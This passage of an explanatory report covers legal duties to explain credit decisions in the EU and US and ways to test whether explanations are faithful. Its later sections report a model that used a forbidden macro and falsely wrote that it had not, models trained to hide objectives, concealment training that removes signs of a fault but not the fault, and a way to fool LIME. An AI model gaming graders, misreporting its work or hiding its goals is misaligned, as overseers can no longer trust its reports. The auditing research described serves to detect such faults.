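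If our lender bought its model from another company, Article 13 could help the loan officer learn that the model is less accurate for people with unusual careers, but it would not give the applicant anything directly. It does not ban opaque models or set a test for whether an explanation accurately reflects how the model works. A provider could supply saliency maps or Shapley values without showing that they help users make better decisions.

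Article 86 is for affected people. According to the text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can demand an explanation from the deployer when

- the deployer made a decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one used in critical infrastructure,
- the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way, and
- the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

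The deployer then has to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the CJEU's ruling, this wording does not expressly require an explanation of what was actually applied. A court might well decide that a false explanation cannot be meaningful. But a lender could argue that it need only tell our applicant that a model scored her application, that an officer reviewed the score and that her debt and job history counted against her, without explaining how the two combined.

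Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, concludes that it matters only when someone has no right to an explanation under the GDPR. The GDPR's rules apply to decisions based solely on automated processing, while Article 86 covers any decision based on a system's output. Article 86 is therefore mainly useful for decisions in which a person plays a real part. *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that draft guidelines from the European Commission treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk, so adding a loan officer would not take our lender's model out of that category.

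Article 86 gives patients less than it gives applicants, because software that reads scans is usually high-risk as a medical device, not because Annex III lists it. A hospital that uses the software will therefore receive information under Article 13, but a patient whose tumour it missed will generally have no right to an explanation under Article 86. Neither article applies to a decision that a person makes without AI.

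A 2023 EU directive on consumer credit also lets borrowers request a clear explanation and a human review when a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if an officer makes the final decision. Member states were due to apply it from 20 November 2026. Article 86 may therefore add little for ordinary consumer loans.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

Article 13 was due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026. Less than two weeks before that date, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 13 now applies from 2 December 2027 to lending models and other systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to medical devices and other regulated products.

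The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter of the Act. That chapter follows the general start date, so Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that provisions the amendment did not postpone began to apply on that day.

Our applicant may still be unable to use the right in Article 86. The article that defines high-risk systems does not apply to the uses in Annex III until December 2027. Article 111, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, also exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts a lending model in use in December 2026 from the whole regime, so a private lender that kept the same design could avoid Article 86 indefinitely. Public authorities have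 to comply by 2 August 2030. A court could read these provisions more generously, since it is odd for a right to take effect 16 months before anyone can use it.

The GDPR may also change. The Commission proposed amendments to it in November 2025, and according to Kowalski the European Parliament was still considering them in August 2026. Until they pass, the CJEU's ruling is the firmest basis for demanding an explanation from a lender that automates its decisions.

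### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before they used neural networks. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Act through *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011). A lender generally has 30 days to tell an applicant that it has refused her, and it must either state the reasons or tell her that she can request them within 60 days.

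A lender must give the specific, principal reasons for refusing an applicant. It may not simply write that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or did not reach the required score. Our lender therefore could not send her a refusal letter that gave only her score of 50.

The CFPB's official commentary on the regulation also requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The reasons must therefore be faithful, but the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The commentary sets no maximum number of reasons but suggests that more than four are unlikely to help. Our applicant might receive a letter listing only "level of debt" and "length of employment". The letter would be accurate, and it would let her correct a wrong start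 date. But unlike the explanation the CJEU suggested, it would not tell her that fixing either problem alone would have got her the loan.

Many lenders use a sample form with a checklist of reasons, but they are not allowed to tick the closest reason if it is not the real one. BankersOnline, a website for bank staff, repeats an example from the rules in which a lender that considers only bank references has to write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

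The same duty applies when a person decides. According to the CFPB's *Supplement I to Part 1002* (2014), the reasons must then relate to the factors in the applicant's record that the decision-maker reviewed. If a lender uses a model first and an officer second, the reasons must come from the stage at which the applicant failed. Zerilli and colleagues defend a similar equal treatment of people and models on philosophical grounds. But the duty is easier to enforce against a model, because an examiner can re-run it.

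### Two lawful ways to choose the reasons

A model may use hundreds of factors, so the lender has to decide which were the principal ones. The CFPB's commentary accepts two methods, along with any other that gives substantially similar results. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and reports the factors on which she fell furthest below it. The average can be that of all applicants or of those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark.

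These methods suit a traditional scorecard, in which each factor earns its own points. Our lender's model also has a 15-point penalty for the combination of high debt and a short job history. The table shows how the choice of comparison and the treatment of the penalty affect the result. As before, 20% of applicants have high debt and 40% have short job histories. Nobody scores between 60 and 69, so the nearest successful applicants have high debt and long job histories, and score 70.

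| Comparison | Points lost on debt | Points lost on job history | Points lost on the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest successful applicants | 0 | 20 | Counted under job history |
| All applicants, using Shapley values | 16.4 | 8.4 | Shared between the two |
| All applicants, combination as a separate factor | 8 | 3 | 13.8 |

If a lender could name only one reason, it would blame her job history under the first comparison, her debt under the second and the combination under the third. Here the lender can avoid the difficulty by naming both problems. But if a model had 200 inputs and the lender could list only four reasons, it could choose a method that kept an embarrassing factor off the list. Under the commentary, a lender may not leave out any principal reason, but this does not help much when the method determines which reasons count as principal. The duty to be accurate therefore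 does not settle the disagreement between explanation methods that Krishna and colleagues found in their study of data scientists.

### Withdrawn guidance on complex models

The CFPB once addressed opaque models directly in Circular 2022-03, issued in May 2022. It stated that lenders could not use complex algorithms if doing so prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB to lenders*, 2022). *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders using AI could not rely on the sample checklist if it did not accurately describe their actual reasons. *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law*, by the lawyers Mogilnicki and Stein (2023), objected that the second circular conflicted with existing law and created uncertainty.

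Neither circular remains in force, because the CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (*Withdrawn Guidance*). According to NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the bureau was generally withdrawing guidance because of a new policy against issuing it, and did not dispute the documents' content in its notice. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the notice as calling the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but stating that the bureau should not enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime.

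*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a trade-magazine column, reports that the bureau issued Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026 to replace its withdrawn 2022 circular. According to the column, the new circular holds lenders responsible for giving accurate reasons even when their models are uninterpretable. Liput runs a company that sells risk-management services to lenders, and his description closely resembles the 2022 circular, so the column is weak evidence that the bureau has reversed its position.

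The underlying duty does not depend on any of these circulars. The regulation and its official commentary still require specific reasons that accurately describe what the lender considered, even when the model is complicated. A lender that cannot work out why its network refused someone still risks breaking the law. But the regulator no longer has a statement that spells this out, and the lender may judge that the regulator is less likely to act.

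### What the refused applicant could demand

In practice, our applicant's rights would depend on how the lender reached its decision as well as on where she lived.

| Who decides | In the European Union | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | The principal reasons, from the factors the model scored |
| An officer who sees the model's score | Probably the same if the officer draws strongly on the score, and otherwise an explanation under the consumer credit directive | The principal reasons, from the stage at which she failed |
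| An officer without a model | A copy of her data, but no right to reasons under these laws | The principal reasons, from the factors the officer reviewed |

These rules do not entitle her in either place to the repayment records that could show whether the 15-point penalty is justified. An explanation of her own refusal also would not reveal that the lender refuses applicants born abroad more often than others. In the United States, proving that disparity would now achieve less than it once did. A CFPB rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 kept the duty to give reasons but removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Under that test, an applicant could challenge a neutral-looking lending rule because it put a protected group at a disadvantage, without proving that the lender intended to discriminate.

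## What tests should an explanation pass before people rely on it?

European and American law both require the reasons a lender gives to be accurate, but neither sets a test for accuracy. Standards bodies and researchers have proposed what explanations should achieve, and experimenters have devised ways to check whether they achieve it. Most of these checks involve running the model again and comparing what it does with the explanation.

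### Three proposals and what they leave unmeasured

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a set of principles by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They would require four things of an explainable system:

- It supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or for how it works.
- The people who receive the explanation understand it.
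- The explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
- The system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The first principle sets no standard of quality, so a letter giving false reasons would satisfy it. The second and third can conflict, because a detailed account may be accurate but too long for our applicant to use. Phillips and colleagues surveyed ways to measure both but left out the fourth because they found so little work on it. To test the fourth, a lender could start by mixing impossible applications, such as one from a 21-year-old with 15 years in the same job, with real ones. It would then count how often the model declined to score an impossible application and how often it needlessly declined to score a real one. The principles also set no pass marks, such as how accurate an explanation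 has to be.

In September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical specification, TS 6254, that defines explainability as a property that lets a given audience "comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour" (ISO/IEC, 2025). Someone who believes a convincing but false letter has not comprehended the reasons, so the definition implies that explanations should be faithful. But a lender needs a way to tell whether readers understand the reasons or are only convinced. The specification describes methods and guides organisations in choosing between them at each stage of a system's life. A draft from March 2025 also has an annex on risks such as over-interpretation and excessive persuasion. A lender that follows such guidance can justify its choice of method, but it still has to find out whether the method works on its own model.

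*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of evaluation by how closely they resemble real use. At the most realistic level, loan officers, for example, would assess real applications using the explanations. At the next, volunteers would do a simplified task, such as guessing the model's decisions. At the cheapest, a program, with no human participants, measures a stand-in for quality, such as the number of rules in a model.

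The least realistic level of testing measures a stand-in for usefulness, and is only as good as that stand-in. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people could more easily predict the output of a formula with only two inputs, but were no better at catching its mistakes, so a small number of inputs was a poor stand-in for usefulness. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest building a large grid of real tasks and explanation methods, recording how well each method helped with each task, and looking for patterns. They admit that this would be expensive, since each pairing of task and method needs its own experiment. Even the most realistic level of testing does not show that an explanation is faithful to the model, because people can make better decisions with an explanation that has nothing to do with how the model works.

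### Changing the factor that the explanation names

Anyone who can run the model can test whether an explanation is faithful:

1. Before running anything, turn the explanation into a prediction. If the lender blames high debt, the score should rise when the debt falls.
2. Change that factor alone and run the model again.
3. Compare the result with the prediction, including its size if the explanation gives one.
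4. Change factors that the explanation leaves out. The output should stay about the same.
5. Repeat this for many cases and count how often the predictions were right.

If the lender blamed our applicant's income, the explanation would fail step 3, because her score stays at 50 whatever she earns. If the lender blamed only her debt, the explanation would pass step 3 but fail step 4, because a longer job history would also have got her the loan.

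Our applicant's Shapley values, compared with a typical applicant, are −17.5 for debt and −12.5 for job history. She might conclude that she would have scored 67.5 with less debt and 62.5 with a longer job history, but the model would give her 75 and 70. If most applicants read the values that way, a lender that prints them in a letter will mislead people. A test of the letter should therefore check whether the predictions readers draw from it are correct.

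Changing a factor can also create an input unlike any the model was trained on. Phillips and colleagues describe tests in which researchers deleted the pixels that a saliency map ranked highest and measured how much the network's score fell. But deleting pixels may lower the score no matter which ones are removed, because the network wasn't trained on damaged pictures. Hooker and colleagues therefore retrained the network on the damaged pictures before measuring its accuracy. Retraining avoids this problem but produces a different network, so the test shows whether the deleted pixels contained useful information, not whether the original network relied on them.

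### Forecasting what the model will do

If people understand a model better after reading explanations, they should be better at predicting its decisions. A researcher can test this by showing two groups the same past applications and decisions, but giving explanations to only one group. Both groups then predict the model's decisions on new applications without explanations, because an explanation of a refusal would give away the answer. The researcher has to ask them what the model will decide rather than what it should decide.

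In an invented example, a model refuses half of 100 new applications, so someone who always predicts approval scores only 50%. The model does what most people would expect in 80 cases but not in the other 20. A third group of people sees explanations that sound sensible but do not describe the model.

| Explanations seen earlier | Expected decisions forecast correctly (of 80) | Surprising decisions forecast correctly (of 20) | Total |
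|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 4 | 72 |
| Plausible but false | 76 | 2 | 78 |
| Faithful | 72 | 14 | 86 |

The false explanations raise the total by six because they encourage people to expect sensible decisions, and most decisions are sensible. But the total alone doesn't show that these explanations make people worse at predicting the surprising decisions, which are the ones a loan officer most needs to anticipate.

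Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest a related test, in which people see an input and the model's output and must work out what change would produce a different output. This is close to what our applicant wants to know. Neither test proves that an explanation describes the model's actual method. As Rudin pointed out about COMPAS, it is possible to predict a model's outputs well while relying on different information from the model.

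### Comparing explanations of similar cases

Two applicants whom the model treats alike should receive similar explanations. One measure of stability is

change in the explanation / change in the input

and a large value is a warning sign. Researchers have computed versions of it by adding a little random noise to an input and explaining it again. They should also explain the same input twice, because some methods, including LIME, rely on random samples.

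Rewording the question is a useful check on explanations from language models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained models to answer questions about another model's activations. These models' test scores shifted by as much as 10% when the researchers reworded a question, for instance by asking whether the assistant had given an answer out of ethical concern instead of asking why it had given that answer. One model also invented a confident but irrelevant reason for an answer about electronic locks. A leading question gives a model something to base a false explanation on, as Nisbett and Wilson's apologetic experimenter may have done with the students.

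But an explanation should change abruptly when the model's score does. Suppose our lender counts debts above $20,000 as high. An applicant with a new job scores 75 if she owes $19,900 and 50 if she owes $20,100. The Shapley value for her debt is 0 in the first case and −17.5 in the second, and this jump is correct. A fairer test of stability would compare debts of $30,000 and $30,200, which the formula treats identically. A dishonest lender could also pass a stability test easily by sending every applicant the same vague letter.

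### Planting a fault and seeing who finds it

These tests compare an explanation with a model's behaviour, but researchers seldom know the full reason for that behaviour. They can get around this by training a model to act for a reason they chose. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective and asked other researchers to find it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*).

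The objective concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. Marks and colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving higher scores to any recipe with chocolate in it. They trained the model on made-up documents describing these errors, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. It then exploited the other five too, which suggested it had learned a general habit of doing whatever reward models score highly. They also trained it not to reveal this habit. When someone asked why it had put chocolate in a dish, it gave a vague answer about depth of flavour.

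Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three that had the model and its training data found the hidden objective, and the one that could only chat with the model did not. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a shorter account of the work, reports that one researcher on the fastest team found the objective in 90 minutes. That researcher used features from a sparse autoencoder to find the revealing documents, but an ordinary search of the training data worked equally well. The features did help explain why the model added chocolate to a recipe. Some that represented errors in reward models were active while it wrote the recipe, and switching them on and off showed that they caused it to add the chocolate.

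Marks and colleagues warn against ranking methods from the results of four teams. The game may also have been unusually easy for teams that had the training data, because a small set of documents described the fault explicitly. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a public copy of the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* so that other researchers could test their own methods.

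In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested natural language autoencoders on the original model. An AI auditor without the training data identified the cause more often when it had the autoencoders' descriptions of the model's activations, but it still usually failed. Anthropic cautions that the game is a simplified case. The descriptions did not help the auditor find significantly more of the odd habits. Descriptions from just before the middle of the network mentioned errors in reward models, while those from a later layer mentioned only individual habits. An auditor with all the training data did worse than one with only the first-stage data, because it tended to search the later stages, which did not contain the revealing documents.

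A method should be tested on several planted faults, because its result on one cannot show how it will do on others. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An AI auditor investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the hidden behaviour each time. With chat alone, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool, in which another model wrote many different passages for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit, and a tool meant to make the models more honest lowered the figure to 22.3%.

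Some tools produced good evidence that did not help the auditor, because it used them too little, could not separate the evidence from noise or failed to draw the right conclusion. Checking an explanation's contents is therefore not enough to show that it will help whoever uses it. The results also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the hidden behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents about the behaviour but gave much smaller gains on models trained on examples of it. A fault that arises by accident may not resemble either kind of planted behaviour. Because every model had a hidden behaviour, the study also did not measure how often the auditor would report a fault in a sound model. An auditor that reports faults in 18 of 20 faulty models is not much help if it also reports them in 15 of 20 sound models.

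A regulator could run a small test of this kind on our lender by copying the formula and adding a rule that deducts 15 points from anyone born abroad. Our applicant, who was born abroad, now scores 35. Compared with a typical applicant born in the country, her Shapley values are −17.5 for debt, −12.5 for job history and −15 for birthplace, so they reveal the planted rule. A counterfactual explanation might not reveal it, because with less debt she would score 60 and get the loan, while a longer job history would bring her only to 55 and a different birthplace only to 50. A letter that listed every change that would reverse the decision by itself would therefore mention only her debt. The letter would be true, but an auditor who relied on it would miss the discrimination.

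### Measuring whether anyone is better off

An explanation is useful to a user if it improves their decisions, measured separately for when the model's advice is correct and when it is incorrect. Doshi-Velez and Kim also compare this with how much an explanation written by a person would have helped, which few studies of reliance do. If loan officers decide equally well with a colleague's short note, the lender has little reason to pay for a more elaborate method.

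Explanations for people affected by a decision need a different test, because these people want to correct or change the decision rather than make it. A lender could take volunteers' files, put a wrong job start date in some of them and send out the resulting refusals. It would then count how many people found the mistake and how many with correct files made appeals that had no chance. Suppose 70 out of 100 people find the mistake when the letter gives a short job history as the reason, and only five do when it gives just a score. The letter with the specific reason is more useful, even if people rate both as equally polite and clear.

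Advice about the future has to be tested over time. If the lender tells applicants that paying off debt would get them a loan, it can track those who pay it off and count how many it approves. A counterfactual that was true when the applicant was refused may fail this test if the lender has since updated its model.

### Four explanations of one refusal

The table compares four explanations that our applicant might receive. The Shapley values and the counterfactual describe the lender's formula. In the other two columns, a language model or a loan officer made the decision and gives the reason, "I refused her because she has high debt and a short job history."

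| Test | Shapley values | Counterfactual | Language model's reasons | Loan officer's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the named factor | Partial: right direction, misleading size | Pass: 75 and 70, as stated | Can be run, but the reasons may omit an influence | Cannot be run on the same decision |
| Forecast other cases | Partial: right decisions, wrong scores | Pass | Weak: unclear whether one problem is enough | Weak, for the same reason |
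| Similar cases | Pass if the comparison stays the same | Pass here, but large models may offer many answers | Uncertain: wording can matter | Testable with disguised repeats |
| Planted fault | Pass: birthplace gets −15 | Fail: only debt appears | Often fails, above all after training in concealment | Shoppers did badly, but few experts have faced such a test |
| Usefulness to her | Low | High | Moderate, if the reasons are real | Moderate, if the reasons are real |

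The counterfactual does best on four of the five tests but fails the one that matters most to an auditor looking for discrimination. A lender could send the applicant the counterfactual and give the auditor the Shapley values. Both explanations do well partly because the formula is so small, so the lender would have to repeat every test for a large network.

The language model's reasons are not necessarily worse than the officer's. They score worse than the counterfactual mainly because they are vague. If the officer or the model added that one problem alone would not have led to a refusal, people could predict other cases much better, and a tester could check the model's claim by giving the model an altered file.

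### Running the tests on a loan officer

The officer remembers our applicant, so nobody can change one detail in her file and get a fresh decision. But a lender can give the officer altered files about different people and compare the average decisions, as Slovic did with his brokers. Colleagues can try to forecast the officer's decisions with and without reading the reasons for earlier ones. The lender can also submit the same application twice, months apart and under different names. These tests are slower and noisier on a person than on a model, and the lender learns more from them about the officer's general habits than about the cause of one refusal.

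Asking for reasons can also change how the officer decides. Phillips and colleagues, who applied their four principles to people, cite evidence that having to put a judgement into words can make it less accurate. For example, people detect lies better when researchers measure their suspicions indirectly than when they have to say whether someone is lying. Calculating Shapley values, by contrast, does not change the formula. A language model that writes its reasons before answering is more like the officer, because the writing can change the answer.

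Phillips and colleagues conclude that people meet the principles only to a limited degree. Juries, for instance, often misunderstand forensic scientists' reports. People do somewhat better at recognising the limits of their knowledge. They are poor at estimating how good they are compared with others, but their confidence in a particular decision predicts, better than chance, whether it is right. An officer who says a case is too unusual to call may therefore be giving the lender useful information, and a lender should check whether its model can also flag such cases.

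### When models learn to pass

Any test that developers use as a target can stop measuring what it was meant to measure. Phillips and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues deceived LIME. LIME runs a model on altered copies of a record, and these copies often look unlike real records. A dishonest lender could therefore build a model that penalises real applicants born abroad but ignores birthplace when it detects an altered copy. LIME's output would then indicate that birthplace does not matter. Auditors could make this harder by testing the model on realistic records and not announcing in advance which method they will use.

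A model can give a deceptive explanation without anyone designing it to. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a training exercise in which Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a programming task without using a shortcut called a macro. It used one anyway and added a line to the program stating that it had not. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it was thinking about how to mislead whatever would grade the work. If developers reward models for explanations that a grader finds convincing, they may get more false statements like this one.

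*AuditBench* shows how training can remove the visible sign of a fault without removing the fault. Sheshadri and colleagues collected conversations in which their models' answers acknowledged the hidden behaviour, had another model rewrite those answers without the acknowledgement, and trained on the result. A stronger version of the training also used the original answers as examples of what not to write. The models' answers then acknowledged the behaviour much less often, but the behaviour remained. After the stronger training, tools that had helped the auditor with easier models often made it less successful. Natural language autoencoders could have a similar problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw little sign of hidden codes in the autoencoders' descriptions but think enough training would probably produce them.

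People adapt to tests too. If loan officers learn that reviewers accept "short job history" without further questions, they will give that reason more often, even when something else led to the refusal.

Auditors can reduce the risk by keeping some tests back. To check whether their training had worked, Marks and colleagues rewarded the model for exploiting 47 errors and tested it on the other five. A regulator could let a lender develop its explanations on one set of planted faults, then judge them on a second set that the lender has never seen. Once the lender has adjusted its explanations to find those faults too, the regulator will have to plant new ones.
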